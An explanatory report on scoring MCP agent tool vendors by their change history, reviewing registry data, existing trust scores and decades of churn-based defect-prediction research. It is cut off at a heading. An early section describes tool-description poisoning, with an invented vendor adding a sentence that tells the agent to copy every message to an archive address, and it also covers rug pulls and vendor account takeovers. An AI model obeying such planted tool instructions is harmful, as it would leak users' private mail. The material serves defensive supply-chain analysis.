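# Predicting Risk from Agent Tool Vendors by Their Change History

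## What would a change-history score for agent tool vendors measure?

A change-history score for agent tool vendors is a number that estimates how likely a vendor's tools are to cause trouble later, based on the vendor's past changes to its software. An agent is an AI system, usually a large language model inside a control program, that works through a task in steps and calls outside software along the way. An agent tool is a piece of that outside software, such as a function that sends mail or queries a database. The vendor is whoever publishes the tool and can change it, whether a large company or one person with a code repository. The buyer, the organisation that runs the agent, typically checks a tool before approving it, but the vendor keeps working on it afterwards.

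Software engineers have long used the change records of ordinary programs to predict where defects will appear. A volatility score would apply that practice to agent tools by giving vendors a higher risk rating when they make more changes or make them more often. Whether this works depends first on what the record contains and what the score is meant to predict.

### How an agent uses a tool

Agents increasingly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Model Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the project's main developer kits in July. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over this interface. The host is the application that contains the model, and a client inside the host manages the connection to each server.

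Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, describes how a model uses a server's tools. The client requests the list of tools, and the server returns definitions, each with a name, a prose description and an input schema, a formal list of the parameters the tool accepts. The host gives these definitions to the model along with the user's request. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments, the client forwards the call, and the server runs its code and returns a result, which the model reads.

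After a tool is approved, the vendor still controls its definition and the code behind it. The definition matters more than documentation normally does. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, that the model relies on a tool's description to decide when to call it, and that the description is free text the protocol does not validate. A vendor can therefore change what an agent does by editing one sentence of the description.

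The MCP specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. A server that has declared support for change notices should send them to clients that subscribed, but the notices don't include details of the change, so the client has to fetch the list again. Servers can also set a lifetime for the list (five minutes in the specification's example), so a client may use an older copy for a while. The protocol doesn't require a comparison of the new list with the one the buyer approved. Shen and colleagues write that MCP has no mandatory check of content integrity, and that trust rests on the server's address or its location on the local machine.

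### What the record of changes contains

Larkfield, an invented vendor, has an MCP server with a single tool, `send_mail`, which takes the parameters `to`, `subject` and `body`. Larkfield lists the server in the official MCP Registry, a public catalogue of servers. Much like the sample email server in the Model Context Protocol documentation, the entry gives a server name, a title, a one-line description, a version number and a package to download. It could also give the web address of a service that Larkfield hosts itself. The registry's rules require a new version string for each publication and forbid later edits to a published entry, so the sequence of entries is a fairly dependable log of what Larkfield advertised and when.

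The registry records much less about the tool itself. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records of the 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. None contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no field for them. Suppose that over one year Larkfield makes five changes, and that a careful buyer saves a copy of the tool definition every day.

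| Larkfield's change | Trace in the registry | Trace in the saved definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the one-line registry description | New version, new text | None |
| Renames the parameter `to` to `recipients` | At most a new version number | Yes |
| Adds a sentence to the tool description asking the model to copy each message to an archive address | At most a new version number | Yes |
| Moves the hosted service to a different web address | New version, new address | None |
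| Changes the hosted code so that it stores every message | None | None |

The first of these changes is harmless but leaves one of the clearest traces, while the last, which a buyer would most want to know about, leaves none. Counting versions does not help much either. The registry's documentation advises vendors who only want to correct their listing to publish a prerelease version, so fixing a typo raises the count, while a vendor can change a hosted service without publishing anything.

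What else the buyer can see depends on how the vendor delivers the tool. With a downloadable package, the buyer can compare the code of one version with the next. A hosted service may show no code at all, and a trade-press report, SiliconANGLE's *Manifold scores 7,700 MCP servers in Manifest expansion* (2026), notes that many MCP servers expose only a web endpoint. In the registry data, 73.1% of version records declare a package and 35.9% a remote endpoint (some declare both). For a hosted tool, the remaining option is to call it repeatedly and compare the answers. *ProbeID* (2026) did this and found that 4 of 59 tools behaved differently after 24 hours. The amount of drift a buyer finds, meaning change in what a server advertises or does after listing or approval, therefore depends partly on what the buyer can inspect.

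### Four outcomes, and three things to score

"Vendor X introduces risk" can refer to at least four different events.

The mildest risk is breakage. If Larkfield renames the `to` parameter while a buyer's agent is still using an old copy of the tool definition, the agent's calls fail. Nobody intended harm, the failure shows up quickly, and the buyer's own logs contain the evidence.

An accidental vulnerability is a mistake in the code that gives an outsider a way in. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in mcp-remote, a client package present in hundreds of thousands of developer environments. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the machine that connected to it. Such flaws can go unnoticed for a long time, so a vendor with no reported vulnerabilities may have good code, or code that nobody has examined.

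In a takeover, an attacker gains control of the vendor's account or code and ships a release under the vendor's name. Kraishan points to older package ecosystems, where researchers have catalogued cases of attackers stealing a maintainer's account and then publishing a malicious release. In a deliberate betrayal, the vendor itself runs an honest server until people trust it and then turns it against them. Security writers call this a rug pull, although some use the term for any change of behaviour after the first audit, whoever made it.

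Past changes bear on these four events in different ways. Breakage is itself a kind of change, so a vendor that has often altered its parameters will plausibly do so again. Frequent changes may also lead to vulnerabilities because every edit is a chance to make a mistake, which is the general reasoning behind defect prediction. A takeover depends a good deal on which target an attacker picks and how well the vendor guards its credentials, and a version history contains little about either. A vendor that plans a betrayal has a strong incentive to keep its history unremarkable beforehand. These are only expectations, but they are reason enough to doubt that one score could predict all four.

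The outcomes also call for conflicting responses. A buyer worried about breakage or betrayal is better off freezing the approved version, if the vendor ships a package that can be frozen, while a buyer worried about vulnerabilities needs the updates to get fixes. A high score that doesn't specify the outcome therefore doesn't help a buyer choose between freezing and updating.

The thing that receives the score matters as well. A vendor score helps with the decision to do business with Larkfield at all. A tool score helps decide what an agent may do with `send_mail`, and a release score helps decide whether to install version 1.4.0 today. The evidence available for these decisions is quite different:

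- Vendor scores pool products that may have little in common. The security startup Manifold has indexed more than 206,000 agent components from 31,472 publishers, according to SiliconANGLE, or between six and seven each on average.
- Tool scores need a history that the registry does not hold. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool declarations from the source code of 4,238 repositories, about 16 per repository, but only by reading the code. A buyer who wants a history for each tool has to save the definitions as they change.
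- Release scores have the most natural data, since each release has a date and, where the code is public, a size. But only 8,900 of the 21,643 servers had published more than one version, so for 59% of them there was no earlier release to learn from.

Each registry record describes a server, the level between vendor and tool, so studies of the registry count servers. A result about servers may not hold for the vendors who own them. For example, Larkfield might leave nine servers unchanged for a year and rewrite the tenth every week.

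### How to tell a good score from a bad one

Suppose a buyer wants to predict which vendors will have a serious vulnerability, and scores 100 vendors in January. The score puts each vendor in one of three bands and assigns each band a probability. By December, five of the vendors have had a serious vulnerability. Prediction researchers call this recorded outcome the label. The numbers in this example are invented.

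| Band | Vendors | Probability given in January | Had a serious vulnerability | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 50% | 4 | 20% |
| Medium | 30 | 10% | 1 | 3% |
| Low | 50 | 1% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 100 | 13.5% (average) | 5 | 5% |

The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens, is 5% here. Plain accuracy is a useless measure for rare events because a rule that clears every vendor is right 95% of the time but misses every event.

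If the buyer flags the High band for closer review, precision, the share of flagged vendors that turn out bad, is 4 of 20, or 20%. Recall, the share of bad vendors that are flagged, is 4 of 5, or 80%. Twenty vendors drawn at random would include one bad one on average, so the score does four times better than chance. Whether finding four bad vendors is worth sixteen wasted reviews depends on the cost of a review and the cost of a missed vulnerability. If the buyer flags the Medium band too, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 10%.

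AUC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen bad vendor above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. The table has 5 × 95 = 475 such pairs. The bad vendor is in the higher band in 366 of them and in the same band in 93, so the AUC is (366 + 46.5) / 475, or about 0.87. Random ranking would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

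Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and what then happens. The invented score is poorly calibrated. It gave vendors in the High band a 50% chance of turning out bad, but 20% did, and across all vendors it implied between 13 and 14 bad cases when there were five. Relabeling the bands 20%, 3% and 0% would fix the calibration on these data without changing precision, recall or AUC, because the vendors would stay in the same order. A good ranking is enough for a buyer who only wants to know whom to audit first. A buyer who wants to weigh the risk against a price or the cost of switching vendors needs accurate probabilities, which can be checked with standard tools such as reliability diagrams and Brier scores. Either way, five bad vendors is a small sample, and moving one into or out of the High band changes recall by 20 percentage points.

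### Scores that already exist

The most explicit formula comes from telecommunications. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, propose a trust score for the tools with which agents run mobile networks; all three work at Ericsson, the network equipment maker. Each tool starts at 100 and loses points for five kinds of evidence:

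score = max(0, 100 − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅))

Each p is a penalty from 0 to 100, and the network operator sets the weights w, which add up to 1. The penalties cover drift, access outside the tool's declared scope, worsening network performance after the tool acts, inconsistent recommendations, and detected anomalies. In the paper's running example, a faulty update moves a tool's recommended antenna settings 60% of the permitted distance away from the approved baseline. The drift penalty is then 60, and at a weight of 0.3 it lowers the score from 100 to 82. A performance penalty of 40 at weight 0.25 lowers it to 72, and an anomaly penalty of 15 at weight 0.2 lowers it to 69. Below 70, the tool moves from "Trusted" to "Monitored". With these weights, drift alone cannot cause that change, because the maximum drift penalty leaves the score at exactly 70.

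Drift in this formula is the distance between a tool's output and a baseline that the operator approved. The tool's version number is stored but does not affect any penalty, so a vendor could release daily and keep its score of 100 as long as the recommendations stayed near the baseline. Each anomaly adds a penalty that fades with time, so the score reflects past misbehaviour but does not record past changes to the tool.

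The scheme was evaluated in a simulation with three vendors, 15 agents and 30 tools. In 200 of the runs, the mechanism that lowers the scores of tools that depend on a degraded one reached a precision of 68.3% and a recall of 91.7%. Those figures measure how well the mechanism recovered faults injected under the paper's own assumptions, and the test included no real vendor's record.

*MCPShield* (2026), a defence layer for MCP agents, comes nearer to using change as evidence. It has a language model compare a tool's recent behaviour with an earlier baseline window and rate the drift from 1 to 5. The signals include changed definitions, a changed number of tools and contact with new web domains. But the model's instructions include the line "Changes alone are not malicious" and reserve high ratings for behaviour that contradicts the tool's description or has risky side effects. A pure volatility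 score would instead treat change itself as a sign of risk. The evaluation tests whether the defence can detect misbehaviour during a drift attack, which is a different task from forecasting which vendors will misbehave.

Commercial ratings mostly measure a tool's present state. Harness' *MCP Risk Score* describes how Traceable, a security product, scores tools. Traceable rates the likelihood of an exploit from how exposed the tool is, how strong its authentication is and how severe its known issues are. It rates the impact from the sensitivity of the data the tool returns and from labels the customer assigns. A table then converts each combination into a number from 0 to 10. Customers can edit both the inputs and the table, but the inputs do not include change history.

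Manifold's Lineage Score draws on authorship history, repository age and commit patterns (a commit is one recorded change to the code), according to SiliconANGLE. A separate Safety Score covers what the server declares about itself. SiliconANGLE's article doesn't give the weights, so it is unclear whether frequent commits raise or lower a vendor's score.

PointGuard AI's *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers. Two-Thirds Aren’t Safe for Enterprise Use* grades servers from A to F, with 50% of the weight on security, 30% on operational maturity and 20% on adoption. Operational maturity includes how quickly a project resolves reported issues. A vendor that fixes issues quickly therefore gains points, while a volatility score would mark the same vendor down for the changes those fixes produce. Both approaches have some merit, and which one is right for a given outcome is an empirical question.

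The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has stopped using track records in RiskRubric, its rating for AI models, where reputation had 5% of the weight. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced an extension to MCP servers and dropped the reputation component, arguing that it had conflated the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. This is a fair objection to a blended grade, but it doesn't settle whether a track record has predictive value by itself.

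None of these descriptions reports comparing scores with later incidents. Bharti (2026) comes closest to a forward-looking test in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, ranking registry entries by how much they had changed in the past and checking which ones changed next. The outcome being predicted was another change to the registry entry, which may be as harmless as a reworded description.

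## Does software that changes more have more defects?

Bharti used past changes to predict further changes. A volatility score also needs evidence that change is linked to trouble. Researchers have studied that link longest in ordinary software, since the 1990s. They call the amount a piece of software changes over a period its churn. Programmers store their code in version control systems, which log every edit, so churn is easy to measure.

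### Adding up past changes

Graves, Karr and colleagues (2000), in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, studied 1.5 million lines of code from a telephone switching system. A few hundred developers had changed this code about 130,000 times. The researchers used the records as of 31 March 1994 to try to explain how faults over the next two years were distributed across 80 modules, or groups of related files. Developers logged more than 1,500 faults in that time. Eighteen modules had none, and four had more than a hundred each.

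The study's baseline model assumed that each module would keep its share of faults from the previous two years, and it proved hard to beat. A second model used the number of past changes and the average age of the code. Expected faults rose in proportion to the number of changes and fell by about a third for each year of average code age. Once the model included the number of changes, adding the module's length did not improve its predictions.

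The best model gave every past change its own contribution:

fault potential = Σ e^(−α(t − Tₘ)) × log(Lₘ)

The sum runs over all changes m to the module. Tₘ is the date of a change and t is the present, both in years. Lₘ is the number of lines the change added or deleted, and α sets how fast old changes lose influence. The model fit best at α = 0.75, where a change keeps 47% of its weight after a year. With natural logarithms, a change of 1,000 lines contributes 6.9 on the day it happens and 3.3 a year later, while ten 10-line changes contribute 23 in total on the day they happen. Frequent small edits therefore count for more than one large edit. A change that adds a single line contributes nothing, because log 1 is 0. The sentence that Larkfield, the invented vendor, added to its tool description could be such a change.

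On an error measure suited to counts, where lower is better, the best model scored 631.0, the model with changes and age 697.4, and the yardstick 757.4. Graves and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets to see how often chance would produce such gaps. A gap as large as the one between the two leading models appeared in 13% of the datasets, and one as large as the gap between the best model and the yardstick appeared in 4.2%. The test somewhat favored the two leading models because the researchers tuned both on the same faults they were trying to explain.

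The decay rate, α, is the least certain part of the formula. When Graves and colleagues repeated the analysis on a single year from the middle of the period, the best α rose from 0.75 to 12. A three-month-old change keeps 83% of its weight when α is 0.75 and 5% when it is 12. They found this troubling and suspected that 12 was the anomaly. Anyone applying the formula to vendors would have to choose α with little evidence.

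The fault counts were also inconsistent. Two organisations maintained the code, and for a problem that led the domestic one to file a single report, the international one filed four on average. Graves and colleagues corrected for this, but a buyer comparing the incident records of two outside vendors usually won't know how each vendor counts incidents.

### Dividing churn by size

A large program usually has more changed lines than a small one, whatever its quality. Nagappan and Ball (2005), in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, therefore compared absolute churn with relative churn, which is churn divided by a measure such as program size. They studied the changes between Microsoft's Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack, a bundle of updates. The code had 44.97 million lines in 96,189 files, which compiled into 2,465 binaries (the program files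 that a computer runs). For each binary, they calculated defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines.

They defined eight relative measures. The last column below gives each measure's rank correlation with defect density. The correlation is 1 when both put the binaries in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Definition | Rank correlation with defect density |
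|---|---|---|
| M1 | Lines added or changed / total lines | 0.883 |
| M2 | Lines deleted / total lines | 0.798 |
| M3 | Files changed / all files | 0.868 |
| M4 | Number of changes / files changed | 0.288 |
| M5 | Weeks that files were open for editing / all files | 0.729 |
| M6 | Lines added, changed or deleted / weeks of editing | 0.374 |
| M7 | Lines added or changed / lines deleted | 0.288 |
| M8 | Lines added, changed or deleted / number of changes | 0.262 |

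Some of the measures exist to check others. For example, M1 and M2 cannot distinguish writing new code from reworking old code, but M7 is high when programmers are mostly writing new code.

Nagappan and Ball then fitted regression models and compared their R², the share of the variation in defect density that a model accounts for. The model with absolute measures, such as total lines, lines changed and number of changes, had an R² of 0.052, compared with 0.811 for the model with the eight relative measures. To test the second model's predictions, they fitted it to 1,645 randomly chosen binaries and applied it to the other 820. The predicted and actual densities had a rank correlation of 0.929, and three more random splits gave correlations between 0.892 and 0.931.

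They also sorted the binaries into fault-prone and not fault-prone, using a cutoff slightly below the average defect density. Their best version classified 2,195 of the 2,465 binaries correctly, or 89.0%. They do not report how many binaries belonged in each group, so it is unclear how much better this is than putting every binary in the larger group.

### How much of the result comes from the division?

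M1 is changed lines divided by total lines. Defect density is defects divided by total lines. When two quantities share a divisor, the division alone can make them rise and fall together, as three invented binaries show:

| Total lines | Lines changed | Defects | M1 | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 3 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

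Here, the more changed lines a binary has, the fewer defects it has. But M1 and defect density rank the three binaries in the same order, with a rank correlation of 1, because the small binary is high on both measures and the big one is low on both.

It is hard to tell how much of the real 0.883 comes from the shared divisor. Of the eight measures, the four that divide by the size of the binary, in lines or files, have correlations between 0.73 and 0.88, and the other four have correlations between 0.26 and 0.37. This gap would appear if the shared divisor produced much of the correlation, but also if churn relative to size really is what matters.

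The very low figure for absolute churn is also partly due to the setup, since Nagappan and Ball used totals to explain a ratio. In a later paper, *Using Software Dependencies and Churn Metrics to Predict Field Failures* (2007), they counted failures in the six months after the release of Windows Server 2003 and did not divide by size. Across 2,075 binaries, three absolute churn measures had rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 with the number of failures. Size probably accounts for some of that correlation, because a bigger binary has more code that can change or fail.

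A cleaner test is to predict the number of defects with size as a separate input. Graves and colleagues did this and found that the number of changes still mattered, while length did not. The link between change and defects therefore doesn't depend on dividing by size, although the strength of the Windows result might.

All the 2005 data come from one company and one pair of releases. The 820 test binaries belonged to the same service pack as the 1,645 that trained the model, so the test shows that the model can predict defects in other binaries from the same service pack, which is easier than predicting them in the next release. Some source files also went into more than one binary, so a random split could put the same code in both the training and test sets.

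Choosing between absolute and relative churn can reverse a buyer's ranking of two vendors. Suppose Larkfield changes 2,000 lines of a 10,000-line program in a year, while a second vendor changes 4,000 lines of a 200,000-line program. The second vendor has twice the absolute churn, but Larkfield's relative churn is ten times higher, at 0.20 against 0.02. Suppose also that every 500 changed lines introduce one defect, and that the defects are spread evenly through each program. Larkfield then has four new defects, or 0.4 per thousand lines, and the second vendor has eight, or 0.04 per thousand.

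If the agent uses about 1,000 lines of either program, Larkfield is the riskier choice, with an expected 0.4 defects in the code the agent runs. If a defect anywhere in the program would let an attacker in, the other vendor is riskier. A buyer can calculate relative churn only when the code is open to inspection, which rules out many hosted tools.

### Scattered changes

Hassan (2009), in *Predicting Faults Using the Complexity of Code Changes*, proposed that the pattern of changes matters as well as their amount. When a team edits a few files, its members can keep track of what has happened. When the edits are spread over the whole system, they lose track and make mistakes. Hassan measured the spread with entropy, a quantity from information theory:

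H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of a period's changes that fell on file k. In his example, ten changes are split among four files in shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives an entropy of about 1.69. An even split would give the maximum of 2, and ten changes to a single file would give 0. Each file then gets a score based on the periods in which developers changed it. The most successful version gives older periods less weight, much as the formula of Graves and colleagues does.

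Hassan tested this on six open-source systems, including three operating systems and the database Postgres. He used the second and third years of each project to predict faults in the fourth and fifth, so this was a real forecast, unlike the Windows test. The score with decay had a prediction error 18% to 42% lower than a plain count of past changes, a statistically significant difference in all six systems. Its error was also lower than that of a count of past faults in every system, but significantly so in only four.

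Part of the advantage of Hassan's entropy score may come from its decay, which gives recent work more weight, rather than from entropy. Without decay, the score did about as well as a count of changes in some systems. In the desktop system KDE, for instance, R² was 0.28 for the score without decay, 0.26 for the count of changes and 0.57 for the score with decay. Hassan didn't test a count of changes with decay, so his results don't show how much of the gain comes from entropy.

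Past faults also predicted defects better than past changes in all six systems, though the difference was significant in only two. A buyer with a dependable list of a vendor's past incidents should probably look at that first. But change logs are more often available, which Hassan gives as a practical reason to use them.

### Which single change is risky?

Change-level prediction, also called just-in-time defect prediction, scores each change as a developer submits it. A score for a whole module or file comes later, and someone still has to find the problem inside it. For agent tools, the equivalent of change-level prediction is a score for each release.

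Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, tested the idea on more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. They used 14 measures of each change, in five groups:

- how widely it spreads over files and subsystems, including its entropy;
- its size in lines, and the size of the files before it;
- whether it fixes a defect;
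- the history of the files, such as how many developers had worked on them and how recently;
- the experience of the developer who made it.

They also needed to know which changes had caused defects. For most projects they used the SZZ algorithm, which starts from a change that fixed a defect, finds the lines that the fix altered, and labels the change that last modified those lines before the fix as the one that introduced the defect.

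On average, the model caught 64% of the defect-inducing changes, and 34% of the changes it flagged were defect-inducing. Kamei and colleagues apply these rates to a typical open-source project with 9.4 changes a day, 1.9 of which introduce defects. The model would flag 3.4 changes a day, 1.3 of them correctly. Reviewers can tolerate two false alarms a day, but a buyer deciding whether to block a vendor's release might tolerate fewer.

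The riskiest changes also tend to be the largest, and large changes take longest to review. Kamei and colleagues estimated how many bad changes reviewers would have found with only enough time to review 20% of all changed lines. Reviewers who started with the changes a model scored as riskiest would have found only 5% of the bad changes in open-source projects and 8% in commercial ones. Reviewers who picked changes at random would have found 20%, and those who used a second model, which ranked changes by risk per changed line, would have found 35% on average.

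Size and spread mostly raised the risk in both kinds of project, but several other factors had opposite effects in open-source and commercial projects. A long gap since the last change to a file lowered the risk in all six open-source projects and raised it in two of the commercial ones. More past developers lowered the risk in two open-source projects and raised it in three commercial ones.

### What recent studies add

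Researchers still use the same 14 measures. *Raise or Check?* (2026) applies them to decide how much extra fuzzing (testing with large numbers of generated inputs) a change should get. Others use neural networks that take the changed code itself as input. Yet one of the models compared in *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) uses only the number of lines added, and *KG-Commit* (2026) notes that several studies have questioned whether complex models are necessary. *KG-Commit* also cites work in which models lost accuracy over time as the nature of bad changes shifted. Kamei and colleagues could not have detected this, because their test allowed the model to be trained on changes made after the ones it was tested on.

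The labels marking which changes introduced defects are a bigger worry than the choice of model. Kamei and colleagues found that 5% of changes in the Mozilla project introduced defects, while an earlier study of the same project put the figure at 29.9%. The earlier study did not require each defect to match a filed bug report, and it sampled only part of the project's history. Methods for tracing defects to the changes that introduced them have since improved. *AgentSZZ* (2026), which uses a language-model agent, beat the best earlier method by 15% to 27% on a combined measure of precision and recall. Gains of that size imply that many of the older labels were wrong or missing.

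Defect labels also arrive late. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects, in which the second change repaired a defect introduced by the first. The median gap was 88 days and the longest was 1,215. A vendor's most recent releases will therefore appear to have fewer defects than they do, and a vendor that has just released a lot will have the most undiscovered defects.

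AI systems now write much new code, which raises the question of whether churn figures from human programmers still apply. The evidence so far points to more churn without more recorded defects:

- Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 accepted contributions from AI agents with 2,275 from people. The agents' contributions introduced bugs slightly less often in all four of the periods compared, though the difference was statistically significant in only one and very small even there. They also cite a study of about 110,000 contributions in which AI-written code was more likely to be changed again later.
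- *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers more than 60 million bug fixes. AI-written changes came immediately before a fix to the same file less often than their share of all changes would predict. In a small sample from one agent, its changes added a median of 52 lines, against 28 for people in the same projects.

These comparisons are uncertain. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted only contributions that a project had accepted, and agents often get narrow, well-defined tasks. The study's data end in November 2025, and agents have improved a good deal since then.

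Patel and colleagues found that a model can complete a task and still introduce a defect, which such comparisons could easily miss. They gave eleven models the task behind the first change in each pair. On average, the models completed the task 60.7% of the time, but did so while avoiding the later defect only 14.8% of the time. When told what the defect was, they succeeded 91.2% of the time. Every original change in the set had gone wrong, so the 14.8% figure does not measure how often agents introduce defects in ordinary work.

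If AI-written code churns more without failing more, a score tuned on older projects would overstate the risk of vendors that rely on coding agents. None of these studies tested this directly.

### Why churn can mark risk without causing it

Some of the link is probably causal, but several other things could produce both the churn and the defects.

New features are one possible cause of both churn and defects. A vendor building something new changes a lot of code, and new code has had less use than old code. In that case, the defects come from the code being new, and churn would fall by itself as the product settled. This fits the finding that older code has fewer faults. It also fits Nagappan and Ball's inclusion of M7, a measure meant to pick out new development.

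A module that handles something intricate can also have both more changes and more defects, because developers return to it repeatedly and are more likely to make a mistake each time. Hassan describes a feedback loop in which complex code requires complex changes, which make the code more complex. He says that his results do not show causation and that showing it would take controlled experiments.

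The number of developers may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Graves and colleagues expected modules with many developers to have more faults but found no such effect. Kamei and colleagues found that having more developers was associated with more defects in some cases and fewer in others.

Bug fixes complicate this question the most, because a fix is itself a change. A module with many past faults gets many edits, and if it keeps having faults, the edits will seem to predict them. Hassan left fixes out of his entropy score to avoid this problem, and the score still predicted faults. In four of the six open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, changes that fixed a defect were also more likely than other changes to introduce one.

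Graves and colleagues could not settle from their data whether changes cause faults. Their model using the number of changes and the age of the code suggests that they do, while their baseline assumes only that faulty modules stay faulty. The two scored 697.4 and 757.4 respectively, a difference within the range that chance would produce.

Change history only needs to be a marker of defects to help a buyer choose whom to audit first. To lower the risk, the buyer also needs to know the cause. If edits cause the defects, a vendor that releases less often will have fewer of them. But if the code is hard to get right, a vendor that halves its releases will still have most of its old defects and will fix some of them later.

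## Do process metrics predict defects better than product metrics?

Process metrics have predicted defects better than product metrics in most direct comparisons. Product metrics measure properties of the software as it stands, such as length or complexity. Process metrics measure how people made or changed it, including churn and the number of developers. This result is probably the best argument for looking at a vendor's history at all, since a buyer who can read the code could measure that instead. But the models that did better combined many process metrics. A plain count of changes, the easiest thing to collect about a vendor, did poorly by itself.

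### What an outside buyer can measure

The table lists typical metrics of both kinds. The last column assumes that the vendor hosts the tool and keeps its code private.

| Metric | Kind | Open-source tool | Hosted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | Process | Yes | Only changes to the registry entry and tool definition |
| Lines added and deleted | Process | Yes | Only in the tool definition |
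| Number of developers | Process | Yes | No |
| Main author's share of the code | Process | Yes | No |
| Past bug fixes | Process | Mostly, from change notes and issue lists | Only those the vendor announces |
| Age | Process | Yes | Date of first listing |
| Lines of code | Product | Yes | No |
| Complexity, such as the number of paths through a function | Product | Yes | No |
| Coupling (how many other parts a component uses) | Product | Yes | No |
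| Number of tools and parameters | Product | Yes | Yes |

Even an open-source tool's change history can be misleading. A vendor can develop in private and publish one large change per release, which hides the number of changes and often the number of developers. If the vendor also hosts the tool, the buyer can't confirm that the service runs the published code.

### Comparisons on a few projects

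Moser, Pedrycz and Succi (2008) found that process metrics predicted defects better than code metrics, though they studied only one project, the Eclipse programming environment. They trained three types of model to classify its Java files as defective or defect-free, and allowed missed defects and false alarms to have different weights. The models classified more than 75% of files correctly and caught more than 80% of the defective ones, with a false positive rate below 30%.

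D'Ambros, Lanza and Robbes (2010), in *An Extensive Comparison of Bug Prediction Approaches*, compared many methods on the same five open-source Java systems. Each method predicted how many defects people would report in each class (a unit of Java code that usually has its own file) in the six months after a release. On each system, a method earned points for coming close to the best result and lost one for falling below half of it. On predictive power, Moser's process metrics scored 6 and metrics taken from a single version of the code scored 8. The two highest-scoring individual methods, at 13, combined change history with code metrics. One of them measured code metrics every two weeks and added up the changes. Several combinations of methods scored 15, including one that added past bug fixes to the single-version code metrics.

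Two years later, in *Evaluating Defect Prediction Approaches* (2012), the same researchers compared 25 methods on the same five systems, and process metrics came out ahead of code metrics. This time one of the tasks was to separate defective classes from clean ones, measured by AUC:

| Predictor | Eclipse JDT | Mylyn | Equinox | Eclipse PDE | Lucene | Average rank of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
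| Moser's process metrics | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 6 |
| Code metrics | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 7.2 |
| Lines of code only | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 17.2 |
| Number of changes only | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 19.4 |

Over repeated runs on all five systems, the median AUC was 0.891 for process metrics and 0.875 for code metrics, a small but statistically significant difference. D'Ambros and colleagues suspect that their earlier statistical method had put models with many overlapping metrics at a disadvantage. At least on these systems, the choice of analysis may matter about as much as the choice of metric.

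The bottom row is the most relevant to a volatility score. A count of changes ranked below a count of lines, which needs no history. Hassan's entropy score also did badly in this comparison, although it had beaten a count of changes in his own tests. D'Ambros and colleagues think a single metric may carry too little information, and a score that only counts a vendor's releases would have the same weakness.

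In both studies, the models trained on some classes of a release and predicted defects in the others. They therefore learned from defects found after the release, and a buyer making a forecast would not have that data.

### A test on the next release

Rahman and Devanbu (2013), in *How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better*, avoided this problem by training on one release and testing on the next. They used 85 releases of 12 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation. For each file they computed 54 code metrics and 14 process metrics, including the number of changes, the developers' experience and the activity in files that developers tend to change with it.

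Process metrics gave a higher AUC than code metrics with all four learning methods. Adding file size, or all 54 code metrics, to the process metrics brought no significant improvement. Code metrics alone still reached an AUC of about 0.8. But when Rahman and Devanbu assumed that reviewers could read only 20% of the lines, as a buyer with a small audit budget might, code metrics did little better than a random order.

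Models built on either kind of metric gradually lost accuracy when tested on later releases, up to five ahead, but the decline was not statistically significant, so an old model may stay usable for a while. Both kinds also lost accuracy when applied to other projects, and code-metric models lost more.

### Stasis

The most useful part of the study for a vendor score is its explanation of why code metrics lose. Code metrics barely move from one release to the next, a property that Rahman and Devanbu call stasis. They measured it as the rank correlation between a metric's values for the same files in two successive releases. Suppose that the server of Larkfield, the invented vendor, consists of four files:

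| File | Lines, release 1 | Lines, release 2 | Changes leading up to release 1 | Changes leading up to release 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | 6,000 | 6,050 | 2 | 3 |
| Login | 2,500 | 2,500 | 14 | 1 |
| Archive | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1 | 12 |
| Logging | 500 | 500 | 5 | 4 |

The files rank the same by size in both releases, so the stasis of size is 1. Their ranking by number of changes nearly reverses, so its stasis is −0.8. A model based on size will flag the sending file in both releases, while a model based on changes will flag the login file in the first release and the archive file, where the team has just been working, in the second.

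In the real data, stasis was around 0.96 for code metrics, while the median for process metrics was below 0.5. Models built on code metrics also stagnated, ranking files by risk in almost the same order in the training release and the next one.

Process metrics ranked files that were defective in both releases higher than code metrics did, even though a model that keeps flagging the same files could still be useful for finding these. Process metrics were also better at identifying newly defective files and at dropping files that no longer had defects. Files defective in both releases were larger and had fewer defects per line than newly defective ones. A code-based model therefore sends reviewers to large files where they must read a lot of code to find each defect, which explains its poor result with 20% of the lines.

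### 700 projects

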